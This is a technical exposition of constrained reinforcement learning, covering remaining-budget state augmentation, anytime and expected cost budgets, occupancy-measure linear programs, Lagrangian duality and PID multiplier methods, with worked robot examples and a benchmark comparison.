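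At the junction, the robot's best choice depends on the yard. It has enough budget left for the ramp after a dry yard, but none after a muddy one, so it must then take the level path. This policy earns an average reward of 7. A policy that ignores the yard climbs the ramp with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so a fraction $p/2$ of all runs have a total cost of 4, which exceeds the budget. To keep every run within budget, $p$ must be 0, which lowers the average reward to 4.

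McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the equivalent of the level path earns nothing and the equivalent of the ramp earns $x$. A policy earns $x/2$ if it remembers the first cost and 0 if it doesn't, however large $x$ is.

Tightening an expected budget doesn't solve the problem either. The yard costs 1 on average, so under an expected budget of 2 the robot may climb the ramp half the time, whatever the yard cost. A quarter of all runs then cost 4. Lowering the expected budget to 1 makes every run safe, but only because the robot can then never climb the ramp.

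### The remaining budget

The robot doesn't need to remember its whole history. It only needs the remaining budget, which is the budget less what this run has already spent. If the costs carry a discount factor $\gamma > 0$, the remaining budget before step $h$ is

$$\eta_h = \frac{1}{\gamma^{h-1}} \Big( B - \sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \gamma^{k-1} c_k \Big).$$

The bracket contains the unspent budget, measured in costs of the first step. A cost at step $h$ counts for only $\gamma^{h-1}$ as much, so dividing by this factor gives the amount that the run can afford now. To get the update, write out the same formula for the next step and take one factor $1/\gamma$ outside:

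$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{1}{\gamma} \bigg[ \frac{1}{\gamma^{h-1}} \Big( B - \sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \gamma^{k-1} c_k \Big) - c_h \bigg] = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_1 = B.$$

The new value of $\eta$ depends only on its old value and the current cost, so if the planner adds $\eta$ to the state, the next state again depends only on the current state and action.

Wachi and colleagues use this variable to turn a limit on a total into a limit on single steps. If costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when

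$$c_h \le \eta_h \quad \text{at every step } h.$$

The proof has three parts:

1. After the last step, $\eta_{H+1}$ is the unspent budget divided by a positive number. The total is therefore within the budget exactly when $\eta_{H+1} \ge 0$.
2. Suppose $\eta_{H+1} \ge 0$. Spending can't fall during the run, so a run that ends within its budget was within it after every earlier step too, and every $\eta_{h+1}$ is at least 0. Since $\eta_h - c_h = \gamma\, \eta_{h+1}$, no cost exceeded the remaining budget at its step.
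3. Conversely, if $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step, this holds at the last step as well, so $\eta_{H+1} = (\eta_H - c_H)/\gamma \ge 0$.

(The survey's printed statement adds up the costs only as far as the step before $h$, but its proof covers the whole run.)

The second part fails if costs can be negative, because the remaining budget can then drop below zero and recover before the end. Such a run satisfies the almost-sure constraint but violates the anytime constraint. The planner can enforce either constraint by tracking the remaining budget, which must be non-negative after every step for the anytime constraint but only after the last step for the almost-sure constraint.

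With the larger state, the Bellman equation for non-negative costs is

$$V_h(s,\eta) = \max_{a:\; c(s,a) \le \eta} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}\Big(s',\, \frac{\eta - c(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big) \Big],$$

where the discount applies only to costs. If the cost of an action is random, its largest possible value must fit into the remaining budget. If no action fits, the value is $-\infty$, so the planner avoids every action that might lead there. This serves the same purpose as building the viable set. A robot with 1 unit of charge left, in a place where every way out costs 2, hasn't overspent yet but is certain to.

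The equation meets the definition of per-state enforcement because the planner can list the allowed actions for each pair $(s,\eta)$ without using the past or other branches. This holds for any positive discount factor, including 1. A discount factor below 1 only makes the unspent budget grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 1 left untouched for 500 steps grows to about 152. The agent may then cause about 152 units of cost at once, so a discounted limit can be weak even though it holds on every run.

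### The two corridors again

Under an almost-sure budget of 0.5, the robot in the corridor example starts with $\eta = 0.5$ in both Y and Z. The short cut costs 1, so the only allowed action in either corridor is to go slowly:

$$V(\text{Y},\, 0.5) = 0, \qquad V(\text{Z},\, 0.5) = 0.$$

The expected reward is 0, compared with 1.5 under an expected budget of the same size. The robot can't take the short cut even with a small probability, because every run in which it did would exceed the budget. The planner can solve each corridor separately because no run passes through both.

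The reward also responds very differently to a change in the budget.

| Budget | Best reward, expected constraint | Best reward, almost-sure constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

McMahan and Zhu prove that the best reward under an anytime constraint can jump in this way after a tiny change in the budget or a cost, although it changes continuously with the rewards. They say this is why linear programming, a standard method for expected budgets, fails here. The jump also causes problems in practice for a designer who has to estimate costs. With a budget of 1, the robot may take both short cuts if they cost 1 and neither if they cost 1.01.

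If each language model answer is a run with its own budget, the offsetting between prompts that Peng and colleagues criticised can't occur. But the remaining budget may not be very informative while the model is still writing. If the cost model scores only finished answers, the undiscounted remaining budget doesn't change until the end, so the planner has to estimate which unfinished answers can still end safely.

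### Averaging the remaining budget

Wachi and colleagues extend the reduction to expected budgets by taking the average of each side. They state that a policy meets an expected budget exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_h] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h] \quad \text{at every step } h.$$

This equivalence is correct for non-negative costs, because the update is linear and so also holds for the averages. The survey concludes from this that an expected budget is a special case of a problem that limits the expected cost of each step to a given number $\xi_h$. But the designer of such a problem sets each $\xi_h$ in advance, while $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$ depends on the policy that the planner is still looking for.

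Suppose a robot passes junction A in the first step and junction B in the second. It takes a shortcut with probability $u$ at A and $v$ at B, and each shortcut has a cost of 1. If the expected undiscounted cost may be at most 1, then $u + v \le 1$. The threshold for the second step is therefore $1 - u$, which depends on how often the policy takes the shortcut at A.

No pair of fixed limits can replace the budget. The budget permits always taking the short cut at A and never at B, or the reverse, so $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ must each be at least 1. But these limits also permit taking both short cuts, for a total cost of 2. A different cost function wouldn't help, because each limit would still restrict only one of the two probabilities. Discounting wouldn't help either, because the total for both short cuts would then be $1 + \gamma$, still above the budget.

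The survey calls one problem transformable into another if the second can be set up to allow exactly the same policies. By this definition, the lemma is false unless the limits may depend on the policy. The survey uses the lemma to prove that limits on expected step costs generalise expected budgets, so that proof has the same gap.

Even a threshold known in advance may not help the planner make decisions separately in each state. The corridor problem has only one step, so the threshold is the budget of 0.5. The condition is then $\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 z \le 0.5$, which is the original constraint and still links the two corridors.

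The threshold $\eta_h$ for an almost-sure budget isn't fixed in advance either, since it differs from run to run. But the agent knows its value when it has to act, so the planner can include it in the state. The agent can't determine $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$ from one run, because it is an average over all runs. If an agent with an expected budget tracked its remaining budget and refused to overspend it, it would be obeying the almost-sure constraint and would earn 0 in the corridors instead of 1.5. Enforcing an expected budget locally requires a different kind of added variable, a budget that the policy assigns in advance to each possible next state.

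Wachi and colleagues recommend algorithms for limits on single steps because they are easier to handle than limits on totals. Adding the remaining budget to the state supports this advice for limits that must hold on every run, because it turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step. The lemma is no reason to follow the advice for budgets that only have to hold in expectation.

### Which totals can a run reach?

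McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which must hold at every moment. A car's fuel limit is one example, because the car can't run on the fuel it has on average or will have later. They add the amount spent to the state instead of the amount left, but the two amounts carry the same information when there is no discount.

They first show that the agent never needs to randomise. If a policy respects the limit but sometimes chooses at random, we can replace each random choice with whichever of its possible actions has the highest value. Every run of the new policy was already a possible run of the old one, so the new policy stays within the budget. The reward can't fall, because the best of several values is at least as large as their average. With an expected budget, however, the agent may need to randomise. For example, with an expected budget of 0.25 in the corridors, the best policy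 takes the short cut in Z half of the time.

The remaining difficulty is that a running total could be any real number, and the planner can't solve the Bellman equation separately for each. McMahan and Zhu therefore work forwards first, to find the totals that can actually occur:

1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. For each pair of state and total found so far for the current step, keep the actions whose every possible cost leaves the total within the budget.
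3. For each of these actions, record every pair of next state and new total that may follow.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the run, then apply ordinary backward induction to the recorded pairs.

For the delivery robot, this procedure finds only two versions of the junction, with totals of 0 and 2. Backward induction then chooses the ramp when the total is 0 and the level path when it is 2.

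The forward pass may record dead ends, because it checks only whether an action fits the remaining budget now. The backward pass gives them a value of $-\infty$. If an action that uses none of the budget is always available, there are no dead ends, and the recorded pairs are exactly those that policies within the budget can reach.

### Why the precision of the costs matters

Let $D$ be the largest number of different totals possible at any one step, and let $n$ be the largest number of different costs that one action can have. Planning then takes $O(HS^2AnD)$ time, where $H$, $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of steps, states and actions.

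The size of $D$ depends on how often different runs reach the same total. If every step costs 0 or 1, there are 21 possible totals after 20 steps. If the nonzero cost doubles at each step, so that the first step costs 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4 and so on, all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible cost sequences have different totals.

McMahan and Zhu bound $D$ by the precision of the costs. If each cost has $k$ binary digits, every total is a multiple of the smallest unit, and at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$ totals can occur. For 100 steps, the bound is 51,200 totals with 8 digits but about 860 billion with 32. A second budget squares the bound, since the planner must track pairs of totals. The method is efficient if the costs are coarse and there are few budgets. McMahan and Zhu note that all computers use fixed precision, which technically makes the running time polynomial, but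 acknowledge that the method can still require too much computation in practice.

Discounting makes this problem worse. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and step costs of 0 or 1, different spending patterns always have different discounted totals. (Otherwise, 9/10 would be a root of a non-zero polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only possible non-zero rational roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1.) Twenty steps can produce about a million discounted totals instead of 21, though a tight budget excludes some of them. Endless discounted runs have infinitely many possible totals. McMahan and Zhu suggest ignoring all further costs once they can add at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, costs of at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this happens after 66 steps.

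### One budget is hard, two are harder

A faster exact method probably doesn't exist. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient algorithm. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the most total value without exceeding a weight limit. They express it as a decision process with a single state and no randomness. At step $i$, the agent either takes item $i$, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it, so the best policy gives the best way to pack the knapsack.

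With one budget, it is easy to check whether some policy respects the limit. The highest running total is a time-recursive cost, so backward induction finds the lowest bound on it that any policy can guarantee. If that bound is within the budget, some policy respects the limit.

With two budgets, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At step $i$, the agent must count the $i$-th number against either the first budget or the second. Each budget is half the sum of the list, so the agent can stay within both only by dividing the list equally. The list 3, 3, 2, 2 can be divided into two groups that each sum to 5. The list 3, 3, 2 sums to 8, but no group sums to 4, so no policy is feasible.

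The problem is hard because every run must meet both limits. Randomising doesn't avoid this difficulty, since every run of a random policy would still have to divide the numbers equally. If the limits only had to hold in expectation, the agent could toss a coin for each number, and each budget would receive half the sum on average.

This also rules out an efficient algorithm that always finds a feasible policy with nearly the best reward, because such an algorithm would decide whether a feasible policy exists.

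### Allowing a small overrun

McMahan and Zhu therefore relax the budget instead of the reward. Their approximation rounds every cost down to a multiple of some length $\ell$, so that many totals become equal. For example, with a budget of 10, a run of 100 steps and an acceptable overrun of 10%, $\ell$ is 0.01. If costs are never negative, the planner then has only about 1,000 totals to consider, however precise the original costs were. Rounding lowers each step's cost by at most 0.01, so the true total exceeds the budget by at most 1. Every policy that respects the true budget also stays within it under the rounded costs, so the approximation earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the true budget.

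If no overrun is acceptable, the planner can subtract the possible overrun from the budget and apply the same method. The policy then stays within the original budget, but it may collect much less reward. In the corridors, reducing the budget from 1 by any amount lowers the reward from 2 to 0.

The experiments use knapsack problems with random values and weights between 0 and 1. The exact method takes about a minute for 15 items, because almost all of the 32,768 possible selections have different total weights. With an allowed overrun of 10%, the approximation handles 100 items in 2 seconds. With an overrun of 100%, which permits twice the budget, it takes at most 0.0008 seconds. The version without overruns found the best possible reward in nearly every trial with up to 14 items. Random weights may favour this version because, unlike in the corridors, there are usually many selections just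 below the limit.

### Learning with the remaining budget

A planner needs to know the process, but a learning algorithm can use the same larger state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to satisfy constraints with probability 1 ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). It moves the constraint into the state and changes the reward, which leaves an ordinary MDP without constraints, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it.

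The larger state also lets a policy generalise across budgets. Without discounting, a robot that starts with a budget of 2 faces the same problem as one that started with 5 and has used 3, if both are in the same place with the same number of steps left. Sootla and colleagues report that their algorithms can outperform the leading methods of the time when satisfying the constraint is very important.

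*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) describes the change to the reward as an infinite penalty once the total cost exceeds the budget. An agent that doesn't know the costs can only discover this penalty by exceeding the budget. Wachi and colleagues accordingly list Sauté RL as safe after training has converged, but not during training. If the costs are known in advance, a shield can prevent violations from the start by blocking actions whose cost exceeds the remaining budget, provided that it also excludes the dead ends. McMahan and Zhu describe learning a feasible policy without any violations during training as an important open problem.

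Later work has used state augmentation for other kinds of limit, such as the limits on long-run average costs that Yu and colleagues study.

### A finite penalty for overspending

Jiang and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. Their state includes the amount spent, and the agent receives the ordinary reward while this is within the budget. In the step that takes it over the budget, the agent loses $\lambda$ times everything it has spent so far, and after that $\lambda$ times each further cost. A run with total reward $R$ and total cost $D$ therefore counts as

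$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } D \le B, \\ R - \lambda D & \text{if } D > B. \end{cases}$$

The more common method subtracts a penalty for every unit of cost, whether or not the run exceeds its budget. For the delivery robot, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit makes the ramp worth $10 - 2\lambda$ and the level path 4, whether the yard was dry or muddy. The robot therefore always takes the ramp if $\lambda$ is below 3 and never takes it if $\lambda$ is above 3. If the penalty applies only when the run exceeds its budget, the ramp is worth 10 after a dry yard and $10 - 4\lambda$ after a muddy one. Any $\lambda$ above 1.5 then gives the best policy, which takes the ramp only after a dry yard and earns an average reward of 7.

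In an earlier version of the work, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite $\lambda$ enforces the budget on every run, if any policy can. They also show that a large enough finite $\lambda$ satisfies an *expected* budget. The required size is

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\varphi^*}.$$

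Here $\Psi^*$ is the best reward without any limit, and $\bar\Psi$ is the best reward when every run must respect the budget. The quantity $\varphi^*$ is the budget minus the largest expected cost that any policy can reach, where runs that exceed the budget count as zero cost.

For the corridors with a budget of 0.5, these numbers are 2, 0 and 0.5, so the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 4. At that level the robot takes no short cuts and earns nothing. A $\lambda$ between 1 and 3 would make it take the short cut only in Z, which is the best policy under the expected budget. For the delivery robot, $\varphi^*$ is 0 because the best policy spends exactly 2 on every run. The theorem then gives no finite value, although the true threshold is 1.5. The theorem guarantees that the expected budget holds, but its bound on $\lambda$ can be far higher than necessary.

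For some expected budgets, no fixed penalty produces the right policy. If the expected budget in the corridors is 0.25, the robot should take the short cut in Z half the time. But it always takes the short cut when $\lambda$ is below 3 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 3.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a choice among three routes under a budget of 4. Two long routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a short route has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. To keep the policy random, they require it to choose each route with a probability of at least 0.1, except when they apply the infinite penalty.

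| Policy | Probability of a long route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite penalty | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Finite penalty, or a price on every unit | 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Best policy for an expected budget of 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

The last row follows from the routes' rewards and costs. (The paper gives the expected cost in the second row as 3.8, but the same figures yield 3.4.) Jiang and colleagues conclude that the infinite penalty is too conservative, and that their penalty becomes safe at a $\lambda$ of 1.1, while a penalty on every unit of cost needs 2.6. The difference in $\lambda$ is real, because their method doesn't also make the short route less attractive. But the advantage over the infinite penalty comes entirely from the minimum probabilities. Without them, a finite penalty of 1.1 would also send the agent along the short route every time.

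For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues build the penalty into two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SAC. They begin with a high $\lambda$ and reduce it by 5% whenever no recent run has exceeded the budget, down to a fixed minimum. Their version of SAC also considers only actions that keep the amount spent plus the estimated future cost within the budget. This rule applies the budget separately in every state the agent reaches. In the corridors, it would exclude both short cuts and reduce the reward to 0.

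One test uses an 8-by-8 grid with pits, where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Crossing a pit adds a cost of 1 to 1.5, and the expected budget is 2. Both new algorithms stay within it after 1,000 training runs. A competing method earns more but incurs more than twice the permitted cost. In two simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 15, the new version of SAC earns the most among the methods that stay within the budget. CPO earns about as much but exceeds the budget.

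These results are averages over five repetitions. Jiang and colleagues note that the starting value and the minimum of $\lambda$ may need tuning for each task. The tests also compare average costs, so they don't measure how often a single run exceeded its budget.

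## Meeting an expected budget with linear programming and multipliers

An expected budget links the choices in different states, so a planner has to make those choices together. *Linear programming* can do this by maximising a weighted sum of variables under limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard software solves such problems with many thousands of variables. The planner only has to express the expected reward and the expected cost as weighted sums of the same variables.

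### Counting visits

The probabilities in the policy itself won't do. Suppose a robot opens a gate with probability $u$, and behind the gate it takes a short cut with probability $v$. The expected number of short cuts is $uv$, which is a product of two variables. The planner can instead use the *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

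$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

In the gate example, the number of short cuts is then a single variable. An action has the same expected cost every time the agent takes it in the same state, so the expected total depends only on these counts. To see this, write out the expected discounted cost and change the order of the sums:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\, c(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, \nu(s,a).$$

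The same holds for the reward. But the counts have to fit together, since an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. If a run starts in state $s'$ with probability $\mu(s')$, the *flow equations* are

$$\sum_{a} \nu(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nu(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

The left side counts the visits to $s'$, and the right side adds the runs that start there to the discounted arrivals from the previous step. For the pump that leaks at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation is $\nu = 1 + 0.9\,\nu$. Its solution is 10, which equals the discounted cost of the leak.

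Chen and colleagues, in their work on primal-dual methods, cite a theorem of Altman's that every non-negative solution of the flow equations belongs to some policy. The planner can therefore solve

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, \nu(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, \nu(s,a) \le B.$$

The last inequality is the *cost row*. The solution gives the policy: in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\nu(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\nu(s,\cdot)$ over all actions. (Chen and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and multiply all the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1.)

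The planner doesn't need discounting if runs have a last step. It can set $\gamma = 1$ and use separate variables for each step. But the budget must limit the expectation of a sum. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1. It can toss one coin for both choices or a new coin for each. Both policies have the same occupancy measure and an expected total cost of 1, but the total reaches 2 in half of the runs with one coin and in a quarter of the runs with two. No limit on the occupancy measure can therefore allow one policy and exclude the other.

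### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The corridor problem has four variables, one for each action in each corridor. There is only one step, so there are no arrivals, and the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & \nu(\text{Y, short}) + 3\,\nu(\text{Z, short}) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \nu(\text{Y, slow}) + \nu(\text{Y, short}) = \tfrac12, \\
& \nu(\text{Z, slow}) + \nu(\text{Z, short}) = \tfrac12, \\
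& \nu(\text{Y, short}) + \nu(\text{Z, short}) \le B.
\end{aligned}$$

A unit of budget earns 3 in Z and 1 in Y, so the solution uses the budget in Z first. With $B = 0.5$, $\nu(\text{Z, short})$ is ½ and the robot always takes the short cut in Z, for a reward of 1.5. With $B = 0.25$, $\nu(\text{Z, short})$ is ¼, so the robot takes the short cut half the time it is in Z and earns 0.75. The only deterministic policy that meets the smaller budget is to go slowly everywhere, which earns nothing.

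With a single budget, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than rows. Here there is one flow equation per state and one cost row. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most one for a second action in some state. Each further budget adds at most one more action.

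Chen and colleagues name two drawbacks of the linear program. The planner must know all the transition probabilities explicitly, and the program becomes very large when there are many states and actions. With 10 billion states and ten actions, for example, it would have 100 billion variables.

### A price on cost

At a budget of 0.25, every extra 0.01 of budget would raise the robot's reward by 0.03, or 3 per unit of cost. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ of the cost row. The planner can drop the cost row and charge this price instead, which gives the *Lagrangian*

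$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi - \lambda\,(C^\pi - B).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ in the Lagrangian is constant, and the rest is the expected sum of $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary MDP with this reward, and backward induction works again. The best action on one branch no longer depends on what the policy does on other branches, because $\lambda$ already accounts for the competing uses of the budget.

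Wachi and colleagues point out that the reward and the cost combine in this way when they have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the weight of the cost relative to the reward is multiplied by a constant at every step, so the state has to include the time step.

In the corridors, the shortcut is worth $1 - \lambda$ in Y and $3 - \lambda$ in Z, while going slowly is worth 0.

| Price | Short cut in Y | Short cut in Z | Expected reward | Expected cost |
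|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | always | always | 2 | 1 |
| between 1 and 3 | never | always | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| above 3 | never | never | 0 | 0 |

Any multiplier between 1 and 3 therefore works for a budget of 0.5, but a budget of 0.25 needs a multiplier of exactly 3, which gives both actions in Z a value of 0. The best policy for the 0.25 budget chooses each action half the time, but at this multiplier, always going slowly and always taking the short cut have the same value as that mix.

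### Zero duality gap

A planner can find the right price without knowing the best policy. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian at price $\lambda$. It is never lower than the best reward within the budget, because a policy that respects the budget pays nothing on balance. Every price therefore gives an upper bound, and the *dual problem* is to find the price with the lowest one. For the corridors,

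$$d(\lambda) = \tfrac12 \max(1-\lambda,\, 0) + \tfrac12 \max(3-\lambda,\, 0) + \lambda B.$$

With $B = 0.25$, the bounds at multipliers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 1.25, 1, 0.75 and 1. The lowest bound, 0.75, equals the best reward, so the difference between them, called the *duality gap*, is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds in general for limits on expected discounted sums. The rewards and costs must be bounded, the policy must be free to choose any probabilities in each state, and some policy must meet every limit with room to spare. The last requirement is *Slater's condition*, which fails in Haviv's example, where the only feasible policy meets the limit exactly. (With finitely many states and actions, the gap is zero even then, by the duality of linear programs.)

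The proof relies on the best reward being a concave function of the budget. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets, the result also satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to a policy. This policy's reward and cost are the averages of the original ones, so the best reward for a budget halfway between the two is at least the average of the two best rewards. This makes the function concave, and a standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

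In the corridor example, the best reward rises by 3 per unit of budget up to 0.5, then by 1 per unit up to 1, and stays at 2 after that. These slopes are the multipliers. The argument fails under an almost-sure constraint because the best reward jumps as the budget grows. It also fails if the policy must be deterministic. With a budget of 0.25, for example, the best deterministic reward is 0, but the lowest upper bound the multipliers give is still 0.75.

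A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the network's largest error in the action probabilities. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 3, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 4, while totals can reach 100. They concede that commonly used networks often output only the mean and perhaps the variance of the action, so they can't represent all policies even approximately.

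The result also depends on knowing which process the agent faces. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. In the example, a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the policy has to be good in the worst case. The worst probability for the reward can differ from the worst one for the cost, so no single occupancy measure describes both. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

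### Making the multiplier part of the state

A zero gap gives the right reward, but not necessarily the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that monitors two regions. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base, it has to go to one of the regions. In a region, it can stay or return to the base.

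The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time in each place. To find this policy with multipliers, the planner would give the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in the corresponding region. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, which are the correct multipliers, every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, so the planner can't use them to choose a policy.

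When the best policy has to randomise, some deterministic policy must tie with it at the right multiplier. This is because fixing the multiplier leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that takes the multiplier as part of the state and learns the best action at every price. The multiplier then keeps changing while the agent acts:

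$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{recent average cost} - B)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the corridor robot makes one trip a day with a budget of 0.25. While $\lambda$ is below 3 but above 1, it takes the short cut in Z, and $\lambda$ rises by $0.25\eta$ a day on average. Above 3 it goes slowly everywhere, and $\lambda$ falls by $0.25\eta$ a day. The robot thus spends about half of its days on each side of 3, and takes the short cut in Z about half of the time, without ever tossing a coin.

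If the multiplier starts at 0 and never hits its lower limit, it equals $\eta$ times the total cost above budget so far. With $\eta = 0.1$, the robot has to exceed the budget by a total of 30 units before the multiplier reaches 3. With $\eta = 1$, it has to exceed the budget by only 3 units, but the multiplier then fluctuates more. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost stays within the budget with probability 1, and that the average reward falls short of the best by at most $\eta b^2/2$, where $b$ is the largest possible difference between a cost and the budget. For the robot, $b = 0.75$, so the bound is 0.028 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.28 with $\eta = 1$.

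This guarantee covers long-run averages. If the robot makes only one trip, the multiplier has no time to adjust. Unlike the remaining budget, the multiplier doesn't forbid any action, so it can't keep a single run within a limit.

### Learning the price during training

When the process is unknown, *primal-dual* methods can learn the policy and the multiplier together by alternating between improving the policy with the multiplier fixed and adjusting the multiplier. Chen and colleagues prove that one policy update per multiplier change is enough for the error to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, whereas earlier methods solved the whole MDP for every new multiplier.

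PPO-Lagrangian, the best-known deep version, builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. PPO estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is a small change to the code. Safe RLHF also adjusts a weight on cost during training.

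The multiplier tends to oscillate, always a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost is falling from 45. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost reaches 25, so it peaks just as the cost meets the limit, and it pushes the cost well below 25. The multiplier then falls until the cost has climbed back to 25. By then the multiplier is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots again.

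Their remedy adds two terms to the accumulated violation:

$$\lambda = K_I \sum_{k} (C_k - B) + K_P\,(C - B) + K_D \cdot (\text{recent change in } C).$$

The second term drops to zero by the time the cost has fallen back to 25, so the multiplier falls sooner. The third term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing quickly, even before it passes the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that this damps the oscillations and greatly reduces violations in Safety Gym. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that oscillations and frequent violations remain, and reports up to 74% fewer violations with its own, more elaborate controller.

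Earlier convergence proofs do little to rule out violations during training. Stooke and colleagues note that these proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the limit before the multiplier is large enough to enforce it.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It searches near the current policy, where it can bound the change in reward and cost, and projects each update back towards the policies that meet the limit. Stooke and colleagues say it guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update, but Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee of safety or optimality for CPO. They may disagree because the practical algorithm, unlike the theory, has to estimate costs from samples. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better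 in Safety Gym.

### How the methods compare in practice

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each algorithm ten times per task, for 500 million steps, and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. An algorithm counts as safe on a task if its average undiscounted cost per episode is below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins the task.

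| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks won (of 24) | Tasks safe (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 3 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it at a fixed price | 1 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learns the price | 2 | 23 |
| PPO-PID | adds Stooke and colleagues' terms | 1 | 19 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 17 |
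| FOCOPS | limits each policy change and bounds the cost | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | reduces cost when over the limit, else improves reward | 3 | 14 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit, but it rarely got the highest reward. Some differences in reward have little to do with how the methods enforce the limit. On a task where a robot pushes a block, tightening PPO's ordinary restriction on policy changes raised the reward of three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, from 25–34 to about 81. This put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had done better before the change.

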